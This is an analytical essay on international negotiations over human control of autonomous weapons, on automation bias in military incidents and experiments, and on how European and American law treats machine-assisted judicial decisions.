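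The December draft would also have limited autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to targets that are "military objects". The draft report that the Chair circulated in July no longer included the restriction on targets. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to limit these weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become targets only through their use, purpose or location, and can lose that status. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but has returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the July draft did not include.

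A further measure is that the weapon must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Israel proposed ruling out only changes that would violate IHL, since lawful updates might take place within limits that people had already set. This rule would be much weaker, because it would allow a weapon to enlarge its own search area, for example, as long as no unlawful strike followed.

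Finally, the draft requires that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A weapon with a timer that deactivates it could therefore meet this requirement even if nobody can stop it sooner.

States also disagreed about whether all these measures are necessary. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations, and Israel saw them as practical tools for use where appropriate. The ICRC considered all of them necessary for every autonomous weapon, though the details would vary. Pakistan warned against turning the measures into a list to choose from. Norway thought the Chair had cleverly avoided the dispute with an introductory sentence that made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That wording may have helped the negotiations, but a commander could not use it to determine whether a weapon that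 meets three of the measures is acceptable.

### Why the order of the words changed

The July draft still used the phrase "human judgement and control". During the last session the Chair proposed "control and human judgement" instead, and added that human beings may exercise control directly or indirectly. The new order means that "human", which could previously apply to both nouns, now applies only to judgement.

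Israel had objected to the old phrase because, as a single concept, it might suggest continuous human control over the weapon's operation. The United Kingdom supported the change because armed forces use many measures of control, some for people and others for equipment, so human mechanisms are only one part. It considered human judgement essential because people have to apply the law. Singapore also thought the Chair's changes were going in the right direction but objected to Ireland's additional wording about giving effect to judgement throughout the operation.

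Panama preferred the old phrase but was willing to accept the new order with Ireland's addition. It described human control as the reason the group was created and as necessary for establishing who is responsible for a war crime. Canada also preferred the old phrase but could accept the change if the text kept a role for humans in determining how much control a situation requires. Pakistan worried that "control" on its own might suggest that a machine could control itself. In its statement to the session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked the Chair to link "human" to both words.

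Greece answered Pakistan's worry well by pointing out that the next sentence named human beings as those who exercise the control. The dispute about that sentence was more important than the one about word order. The sentence allowed people to exercise direct or indirect control "provided they determine", from the anticipated effects, that the weapon's use would comply with the law. Pakistan feared that a state could meet this condition with a good-faith determination, even if it could not restrain the weapon afterwards. Like Pakistan, the ICRC wanted people to act on their assessment as well as make it. Israel objected to the "provided they determine" condition because it seemed to require a human determination for every use.

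Türkiye said on the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, that it did not accept that "control and human judgement" created any legal standard beyond existing IHL or required constant direct control in every phase. It also read the rule on mission parameters as allowing autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within parameters that a human had already authorised.

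### What the adopted report kept and deleted

The text was not yet public when AFP reported the agreement, so the first descriptions came from participants. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, the Chair listed the report's contents. It characterises lethal autonomous weapons, confirms that IHL applies and includes prohibitions. It requires control and human judgement, specifies how people exercise them and names relevant measures. It also covers responsibility, accountability and risk reduction during the weapon's life cycle.

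The biggest deletion the Chair explained was a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. According to a United Nations transcript of 3 September, some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while the Chair feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. He therefore removed the paragraph and left the subject to possible later negotiations. Cuba, New Zealand and Chile were among those who expressed concern or regret, according to another United Nations transcript.

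Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists further deletions, of references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The organisation named Russia and the United States among the states that had insisted on weaker wording. Part of the idea behind the technical terms seems to have survived, because the Chair described a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. But understanding a weapon does not make it reliable, since a commander may know that it often mistakes one kind of vehicle for another and still be unable to prevent those mistakes.

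Human Rights Watch also wrote that the final text had narrowed its legal scope from all international law to IHL alone. The Chair described the scope as "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is similar to wording the United States had proposed during the session. Norway understood the American wording to include human rights law wherever that law applies in armed conflict, so the change may have narrowed the text less than Human Rights Watch suggested.

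Neither the Chair nor Human Rights Watch said whether the limit on the number of engagements had returned. The consensus left national positions on the main dispute much as they were. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control was important for complying with IHL but that states should decide its specific forms and methods. In November the parties agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

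### Air defence with seconds to react

Singapore objected to Ireland's wording, citing a hypothetical air-defence system facing missiles or other threats that arrive within seconds. It argued that no human could think or act fast enough to intervene meaningfully while the system is operating, so it would be impossible to require people to give effect to their judgement throughout the operation.

On 4 September the Chair recorded the understanding that whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon depends on what it can do, not on its purpose or primary function. A system that can operate autonomously would therefore be covered even if it was built mainly for a different way of fighting or can also work with a human approving each shot.

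The system can nevertheless meet most of the December measures. A ship's commander who expects a missile attack could activate the system for 20 minutes and restrict it to objects approaching at missile speed within a few kilometres of the ship. She can assess beforehand whether any airliner or friendly aircraft might fit that description. She can lock the parameters, and she can switch the system off if it makes a mistake, though probably too late to prevent the first one. A limit on the number of engagements is harder to set, because a low limit could leave the ship defenceless in a large attack.

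These measures work only if the target description is good. In Kuwait in 2003, the Patriot's criteria were broad enough to fit a returning Tornado, and activating the system only briefly would not have changed that. For fast systems, people exercise most of their control when they design, test and configure the weapon. Deleting the references to design and development therefore particularly affects these systems, though the report still contains measures for various stages of the life cycle.

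Norway's reply to Singapore resolves most of the difficulty. The ability to act on a judgement matters when the law requires a judgement, and IHL requires only feasible precautions. It can hardly require a commander to reconsider during three seconds in which no human could do so, but it can require her to switch the system off when a civilian flight enters the area ten minutes later.

### A munition that searches a town for hours

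Now suppose that an army sends a loitering munition over a town for four hours to find and destroy military trucks. It has a camera, a target profile and a radio link that the enemy may jam. The munition explodes when it hits a truck, so it can carry out only one strike. This table compares it with the ship's air-defence system:

| Measure in the December draft | Ship's air defence | Munition over a town |
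|---|---|---|
| A human assesses legality | Yes, before activation | Doubtful, because traffic and the use of vehicles change |
| Limited target types | Yes, if the profile excludes aircraft | Yes, but civilian trucks may fit the profile |
| Limited duration and area | Yes, 20 minutes near the ship | Yes, but four hours over a town is a lot |
| Limited number of engagements | Possible, but risky in a large attack | Yes, one |
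| No change of parameters without a human | Yes | Yes |
| Deactivation | Yes, but too late to prevent the first mistake | By radio, or by timer if the link fails |
| Military objects only | Yes, against missiles | Doubtful, if civilian trucks fit the profile |

The munition formally meets several of the measures. It has a time limit, a perimeter and a maximum of one strike, and a timer would be enough for deactivation because of the words "and/or". Nothing in the measures makes four hours too long. If the army sends 30 munitions, each is still limited to one strike, but together they could strike 30 times.

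The legal assessment is difficult because the commander has to judge, before launch, strikes on trucks she has not seen, in streets whose traffic she does not know. Under the ICRC's standard, she probably does not control the munition's effects unless the army can restrict the search to a place where only military vehicles go or has good reason to believe that civilians have left. The draft supports the same conclusion, because it prohibits weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit.

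Israel's approach would more readily permit the attack, because planning and technical limits could count as exercising judgement. The attack would still have to comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Norway's approach would also require that someone be able to stop or redirect the munition when new information calls for a reassessment. A timer would not meet that requirement, and a jammed link would be a reason to make the munition abandon its search.

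The army could improve the plan by limiting the search to tanks, reducing the time to 15 minutes and requiring an operator to confirm the target. With that last change, the munition would no longer select and engage a target without human intervention, at least in that mode.

The army could also have the operator choose one particular truck before launch. The mission might then fall outside the characterisation, because the GGE agreed to exclude cases in which the people responsible for the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. Norway's examples were a vehicle with a known number plate and a particular convoy of tanks on a particular road. On the Chair's reading, the exclusion does not cover a general category such as "enemy trucks", because the system would then select which trucks to hit.

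But the operator's choice does not determine what will be near the truck when the munition finds it. In a debate recorded in another United Nations transcript, Norway wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also determined the circumstances of the engagement. Israel thought that what mattered was who had chosen the target, not exactly when the strike would happen. Singapore replied to proposals like Norway's that nobody can determine the weather or an enemy's actions in advance, and suggested that people should take the anticipated circumstances into account. Under Singapore's suggestion, the operator of the munition over the town would at least have to consider where the truck might be in three hours and who might be next to it.

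## When a human approves a machine's target

An operator who has to confirm a target can prevent a mistaken strike only if she notices the mistake and is willing to overrule the system. The best evidence on how often people do this comes from official inquiries into aircraft that American crews shot down by mistake, and from experiments in which volunteers identified aircraft with a machine's advice. The evidence from recent wars, in which armies have used software to propose targets, is so far much weaker.

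### How automation bias works

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). An operator makes an error of commission when she acts on wrong advice, for example by firing at an airliner that the screen labels as a missile. She makes an error of omission when she fails to act because the system raised no alarm, for example by overlooking a drone that the software filtered out as a bird.

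An error of commission, in which an operator acts on a false alarm, usually starts with a series of correct alarms. The operator checks each alarm at first, but as they keep turning out to be right, checking comes to seem pointless and she does less of it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving a system can therefore make its operators worse at catching the errors that remain, even if the total number of errors falls.

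When the system raises a false alarm, the operator sees its label before she has formed her own view. She then only has to decide whether there is a reason to reject the label, not work out what the object is. Looking for a reason takes time and attention, and she will look less carefully if she is also answering the radio or has only a minute to decide. If the interface puts the altitude on another screen, or shows a confidence score without the data behind it, she sees nothing that contradicts the label and may treat that as confirmation.

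Errors of omission are harder to notice as they develop. After the software has pointed out everything of interest for many hours, the operator stops scanning for herself, and no particular event prompts her to suspect that it has missed something.

People can also reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgement even when there is evidence that the machine is more reliable, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Telling operators to be sceptical may therefore simply replace some errors with others.

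### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot crew that destroyed the Tornado in Kuwait had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but not the specific threat from Iraq or how to recognise a false alarm.

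The crew did check the label, by sending a signal to the aircraft's faulty transponder, which did not reply. But the Patriot's software already used a missing reply as one of its criteria for recognising missiles, so the crew was largely repeating the machine's own test. A second, unencrypted identification code that all coalition aircraft used might have helped, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. Seeing the wider air picture might also have helped, but the crew could not do so because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

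On 2 April 2003 Patriot missiles destroyed a second friendly aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. Investigators found that two batteries had misidentified it and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The published summary didn't specify which procedures. Operator error therefore seems to have played a larger part than in the Tornado case, where the crew followed its rules, but it is impossible to tell how much larger.

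*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, examines how such incidents became almost inevitable in the air defence branch. Operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft and missiles, but developers had not fully fixed the problem, and the information did not reach the people who trained the crews. Designers had automated many functions and left the operators to handle whatever the system could not, without working out what that would be or whether people could do it. Over two decades the crew's job changed from operating a weapon to supervising one, but training still consisted largely of routine drills.

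An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) also found that the officers who control Patriot engagements had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had weakened. It would therefore be misleading to blame these shootdowns on two inattentive crews. Hawley warned against blaming the operators too much, since they had done more or less what their branch had taught them.

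The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, thought Patriot's largely automatic operating methods were a poor match for this war. They would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at areas Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

An error that is rare per sortie can be common among the targets a crew fires at. Two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is one for every 20,500. But US Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements, according to Hawley, so the two aircraft made up 18 per cent of everything they fired at. There were so many friendly aircraft for each enemy missile that a substantial share of the targets identified by even a very reliable classifier would have been false. A crew trained on drills in which most targets were enemy missiles had no reason to expect that.

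The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also wanted the Army to fix the transponder system, whose poor performance had been known from exercises for years. Human review is worth much less if the operator can check a target only with an instrument that has failed.

### The airliner that was climbing

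The crew of the USS Vincennes misreported data that the ship's computer had recorded correctly. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's radar and combat system, Aegis, recorded an aircraft climbing through 12,000 feet at about 380 knots. Members of the crew told the captain that it was descending and speeding up. After the engagement, the ship reported an altitude of 7,800 feet and a speed of 445 knots.

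The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the seven minutes between detection and launch from the ship's data tapes and testimony. An operator interrogated the aircraft's transponder and saw a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had pointed his device at the airfield, which civilian and military aircraft shared, and it did not follow the airliner automatically, so the signal may have come from another aircraft. He announced a possible F-14, and most of his colleagues accepted the identification.

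Another operator then repeatedly called out that the aircraft was losing altitude, although his own display would have shown it climbing. Medical experts advising the investigators suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced that a fighter is attacking may reject information that doesn't fit. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed the reports on without checking the display in front of him. He later said he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. One officer jumped up and said that it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge this, but the identification did not change.

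The machine contributed mostly through the design of its displays. Aegis measured altitude correctly, but its large screens could not show it in real time, so somebody had to read it off a small console and say it aloud. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended adding a sign to the large screens showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

Doctrine also made a mistake more likely. After an Iraqi attack on another American ship, the USS Stark, commanders received revised rules of engagement emphasising that they did not have to wait to be shot at. The crew of the Vincennes first labelled the aircraft as unknown and assumed to be an enemy. Under those conditions, missing or ambiguous information counted against the airliner. The captain had known of the possible threat for less than four minutes, and he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats.

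The senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude had mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought this one report was unlikely to have been decisive because so much else was uncertain. He argued that the captain would have had to treat the aircraft as a threat even without the F-14 label.

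According to the official record, several members of the crew misread or failed to consult correct measurements. Crowe pointed out that Aegis was never meant to identify the type of aircraft and that people had to do that. The record therefore does not support Kahn and colleagues, who present the case as an example of algorithm aversion in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the result. The case still matters for any system of approvals, because several people stood between the radar and the launch, and each relied on the one before.

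A recent incident suggests that this problem persists. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, though no one died. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. It does not mention automation.

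### Experiments with the public and with cadets

Accident inquiries cannot show how common automation bias is, because nobody investigates the thousands of decisions that went well. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) therefore ran an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

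Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had either 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right. In a control condition, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

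The main result was that participants' chance of switching after AI advice rose and then fell as their knowledge and experience of AI increased. The chance was 20 per cent for those with the least, peaked at 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Participants also switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested.

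Switching is not always automation bias, since a participant who switches to correct advice has used the machine well. The curve shows how much people relied on AI, but not how much of that reliance was a mistake. The upper end of the curve also calls for some caution, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and distinguished between right and wrong AI advice. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university, scoring only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the scored rounds, compared with 9 per cent for the survey group. In rounds where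 the AI was wrong, the predicted chance of being misled was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the survey group.

This is encouraging for armies, but the reason for the difference is unclear. The cadets had more training in AI, but they were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is hardly better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores, sex, age and attitudes to AI, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested.

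The study's other main figure is less convincing. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. But each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues counted 516, nearly all of them. They therefore seem to have included rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. If so, some cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer were counted as having rejected good advice.

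Neither experiment tested errors of omission, and no participant was tired, under fire or responsible for a real death. Both experiments asked participants for their own answer before showing the advice, whereas a reviewer of a target list sees the machine's proposal first, like a judge who sees a risk score before reading the file. Seeing the proposal first probably makes independent judgement harder, so the experiments may underestimate automation bias in targeting.

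### Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

According to Kahn and colleagues, the Israeli military has used two systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. Accounts differ on how carefully people reviewed the recommendations. +972 Magazine, which brought Lavender to public attention in 2024, alleged that officers spent only seconds on each person the system proposed. The Israeli military denied this and said its analysts examine targets independently. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a later Washington Post investigation, think the claim about seconds is probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

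That explanation does not make the approvals more reliable. If commanders accept moderately confident matches, a reviewer can follow the procedure carefully and still approve many wrong targets. Those errors would result from the policy rather than automation bias, so training reviewers to be more sceptical would do little to prevent them.

Ukraine's armed forces use Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, systems that combine data from battlefield sensors and offer recommendations. Some drones in that war guide themselves over the last stretch of their flight, after an operator has chosen a target, so jamming the radio link does not protect the target. The ICRC would not count such a drone as an autonomous weapon, but once the link is lost, the operator cannot withdraw her approval if the supposed troop carrier turns out to be an ambulance.

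In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System extensively. The system analyses images and combines data to help find targets. Citing a Bloomberg report, Kahn and colleagues write that it gave senior commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. Before the war, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven with a team of 20 to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war.

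These figures cover speed and staffing, not how many proposals were wrong, how many a human rejected, or how long anyone spent on each. A fast system could still have careful reviewers at the end, but saving so much labour removes many of the people who might have noticed a mistake.

### A thousand proposed targets

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong, meaning that attacking them would be unlawful or a mistake. Reviewers then approve all 900 correct proposals and catch some of the wrong ones. These figures are assumptions, not measurements of Lavender, Maven or any other system.

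| Share of errors caught | Wrong targets rejected | Wrong targets approved | Wrong share of approved targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 25 | 75 | 7.7% |
| Half | 50 | 50 | 5.3% |
| Nine tenths | 90 | 10 | 1.1% |

If software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong, reviewers who catch nine errors out of ten still approve ten wrong strikes. Those strikes could kill many more than ten people, because a target may be a house with a family in it. If the software proposes 5,000 targets with the same error rate, reviewers who catch the same share of errors approve 50 wrong ones.

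The review times are also assumptions, with 20 seconds representing the kind of hurried check that critics allege in Gaza and 20 minutes representing a more careful one. Reviewing 1,000 targets would take about 5.6 hours at 20 seconds each, or about 333 hours at 20 minutes each. A team of 20 reviewers could finish the quick checks in about 17 minutes but would need nearly 17 hours for the careful ones. If an army adopted the software to save time, commanders will feel strong pressure to choose the quick check.

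More time does not guarantee that reviewers catch more errors. A reviewer with 20 seconds can perhaps check that the name and address belong together, while one with 20 minutes can look for recent images, ask whether the phone has changed hands and find out who else lives in the building. But if she has only the intelligence that misled the software, she may spend that time confirming the mistake. The Patriot crew's transponder check would have failed no matter how long the crew spent on it.

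Adding a second reviewer has the same limitation. If each of two reviewers independently catches half the errors, only 25 of the 100 get through. If the second trusts the first, as the officers on the Vincennes trusted their colleagues, 50 get through, the same number as with one reviewer. Requiring independence is easier than achieving it, since both reviewers usually see the same file and know that the system has already proposed the target.

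The arithmetic also leaves out correct targets that reviewers reject. If suspicious reviewers turned down 5 per cent of the 900 correct targets, the army would miss 45 of them. Some of those might be rocket launchers about to fire at a town. A commander who wants reviewers to catch more errors has to accept slower reviews or more false rejections, and probably both.

An army could measure the catch rate by putting proposals it knows are wrong into the queue during exercises and counting how many the reviewers reject. The overall rejection rate alone would be ambiguous, because reviewers who reject almost nothing may be careless or may have excellent software.

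### Machines that correct people

Defenders of machine aids can cite the Vincennes. The investigating officer, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data for tactical information. Fear and excitement distorted what the crew told the captain. They expected an attack and imagined that the aircraft was descending, an error a computer would not have made for that reason. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, Fogarty's report named stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data as possible major causes.

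The Defense Science Board also credited Patriot with eight confirmed interceptions and one probable one against the nine Iraqi missiles, none of which caused damage or loss of life to coalition forces. A crew without automation would hardly have done as well against missiles that leave so little time to react. Long-range sensors can also give people more time to think. Crowe regarded this as one of the main advantages of Aegis, though a ship close to an enemy airfield loses much of that advantage.

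These examples show that machines can measure and react better than people under stress, but not that people and machines always make fewer errors together. Testing this would require comparing people with the aid, people without it and the machine alone on the same cases, including cases in which the machine is wrong. The Vincennes is also an easier case for machines than a target list, because radar can measure altitude. Judging whether a man belongs to an armed group requires evidence about his relationships and conduct, and the software may be no more reliable than the informants it relies on.

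The harm a machine's error can do depends on what its output is for. A warning that an aircraft marked as hostile is climbing gives the crew a reason to hesitate, so a false warning loses them a few seconds, whereas a label that marks a friendly aircraft as a missile gives them a reason to fire. In a heavy missile attack, a delay of a few seconds can also be fatal, so the Defense Science Board accepted that such attacks would need a largely automatic mode, while calling for more operator control.

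## What the law counts as a human decision in court

A judge who approves a machine's proposal can make the same mistakes as someone who reviews a target list. But a ruling binds people only because a judge made it, so lawmakers and higher courts have had to decide when a machine's output that a judge signs still counts as her decision. Under European law, it matters whether a human had any real influence on the result. The Wisconsin Supreme Court looked in the record for reasons independent of the software's output, Colombia's Constitutional Court asked whether the judge had decided before he consulted the software, and Brazil has banned some tools.

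### Article 22 and the token reviewer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The rule isn't limited to artificial intelligence, so a program that adds up points can fall under it too.

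There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards. Courts can hardly use the first two, since a defendant has no contract with the judge and cannot consent freely. A court would therefore need a statute to automate its rulings.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation could try to escape it by having a clerk click "approve" on every result. Under guidelines on automated decisions that Europe's data protection regulators revised in 2018, human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the machine's results without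 influencing them, the decision still counts as solely automated.

A judge almost always has the authority to decide but may lack the competence, because someone can know the law very well and still misread a risk score.

### When the score is already the decision

The regulators' test concerns the person who receives a machine's output, but in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the company that produces the output. The case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions.

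The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself a solely automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, companies could get around Article 22 by splitting the work. The bank would have a duty to explain the score without having the information to do so, and SCHUFA, which has that information, would have no such duty. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies.

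As Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, the result depends on a finding of fact about how lenders behave. The same score could count as a decision at a bank that follows it but only as information at a bank that treats it as a minor factor. The CJEU set no percentage at which a score becomes a decision, and the company that calculates the score may not know how its customers use it.

In February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the person's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

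### Separate rules for criminal cases

The GDPR applies when a civil court decides a debt claim, but not when police, prosecutors and criminal courts process data to deal with offences and carry out sentences. That processing falls under the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which each member state has to write into national law. The directive would normally cover a risk score for bail.

Article 11 of the directive also prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision with safeguards that include at least the right to human intervention. A contract or the person's consent cannot justify such a decision. The article also bans profiling that leads to discrimination based on sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion or health. The right to contest a decision appears only in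 the directive's non-binding preamble, but a defendant will usually have a right of appeal under criminal procedure.

The two prohibitions use similar words, so a defendant could argue that the SCHUFA reasoning extends to a risk score that judges almost always follow. The argument is plausible, but the court in SCHUFA interpreted only the GDPR. The defendant would probably have to raise the argument on appeal, because data protection regulators are not allowed to supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity.

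### What the AI Act requires of court software

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates how companies build AI systems and how organisations use them, not whether a particular ruling is valid. It classes a system as high-risk if its maker intends it to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to specific facts. A language model sold to courts for drafting judgments fits this description. The Act also bans AI systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. A simple points table like the Public Safety Assessment may not count as an AI system, because the Act's definition requires a system that infers how to produce its output.

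Purely ancillary administrative work, such as removing names from judgments before publication, is not high-risk. The Act also exempts systems on its high-risk list that don't materially influence decisions, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a human has already finished or do preparatory work for an assessment. A company might claim this last exemption for software that summarises case files, but the claim would be doubtful if judges read the summary instead of the file, since the summary would then determine which facts they know. These exemptions don't apply to systems that profile people.

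Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene in the system or stop it.

Another article requires organisations that use such systems, including courts, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These rules enable a judge to check drafts, but Article 14 does not specify how carefully she must check each one.

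Makers and courts were supposed to comply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed the high-risk duties in amendments that entered into force in July, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". For the uses the Act lists, including courts, the new date is 2 December 2027. Until then, the limits come mainly from data protection law and each country's rules of procedure.

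The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14, which requires that people be able to understand, override and stop a system, therefore does not apply to a munition that searches a town for trucks, although states have discussed similar requirements in Geneva. According to the Act's preamble, international law is the more appropriate framework for military systems. A drafting tool for a traffic court will have to meet detailed, binding rules on human oversight that no EU regulation imposes on an autonomous weapon. If military software is later put to civilian use, the Act applies to that use.

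### State v. Loomis

American courts have approached this question through due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. Eric Loomis, who challenged the use of his COMPAS result in Wisconsin, originally faced five charges. He denied any part in the drive-by shooting and admitted only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing listed him as high risk on all three COMPAS scales, but it also included a warning that risk scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison.

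The judge nevertheless refused probation, partly because Loomis's history and the risk assessment tools suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The judge sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis made three due process claims. He argued that he couldn't verify the accuracy of a score whose formula was secret, that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence, and that COMPAS wrongly took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three. On accuracy, it replied that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in the report, such as the number of his previous arrests, and argue that other information contradicted the scores. This reply is incomplete, because a defendant can confirm every input and still be unable to show that the formula gives one of them too much weight.

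The court accepted that a score would raise a constitutional problem for individual sentencing if it decided the case alone, but found that a score considered alongside other factors gives a judge more complete information. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis thought the formula might count being male as a risk factor, while the state claimed that the software only compared men with other men. The court held that taking sex into account made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on his sex.

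The court then set limits. A judge may not use the scores to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and they may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision. The judge must explain other factors that independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that:

- the company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
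- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and its users must keep monitoring and updating it;
- its makers developed it for the prison and probation authorities, not for sentencing.

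These limits are hard to apply consistently. The court allowed judges to use a low score to divert someone from prison. But if two offenders are otherwise alike and only one has a low score, the other may go to prison because of his score, which the court prohibited.

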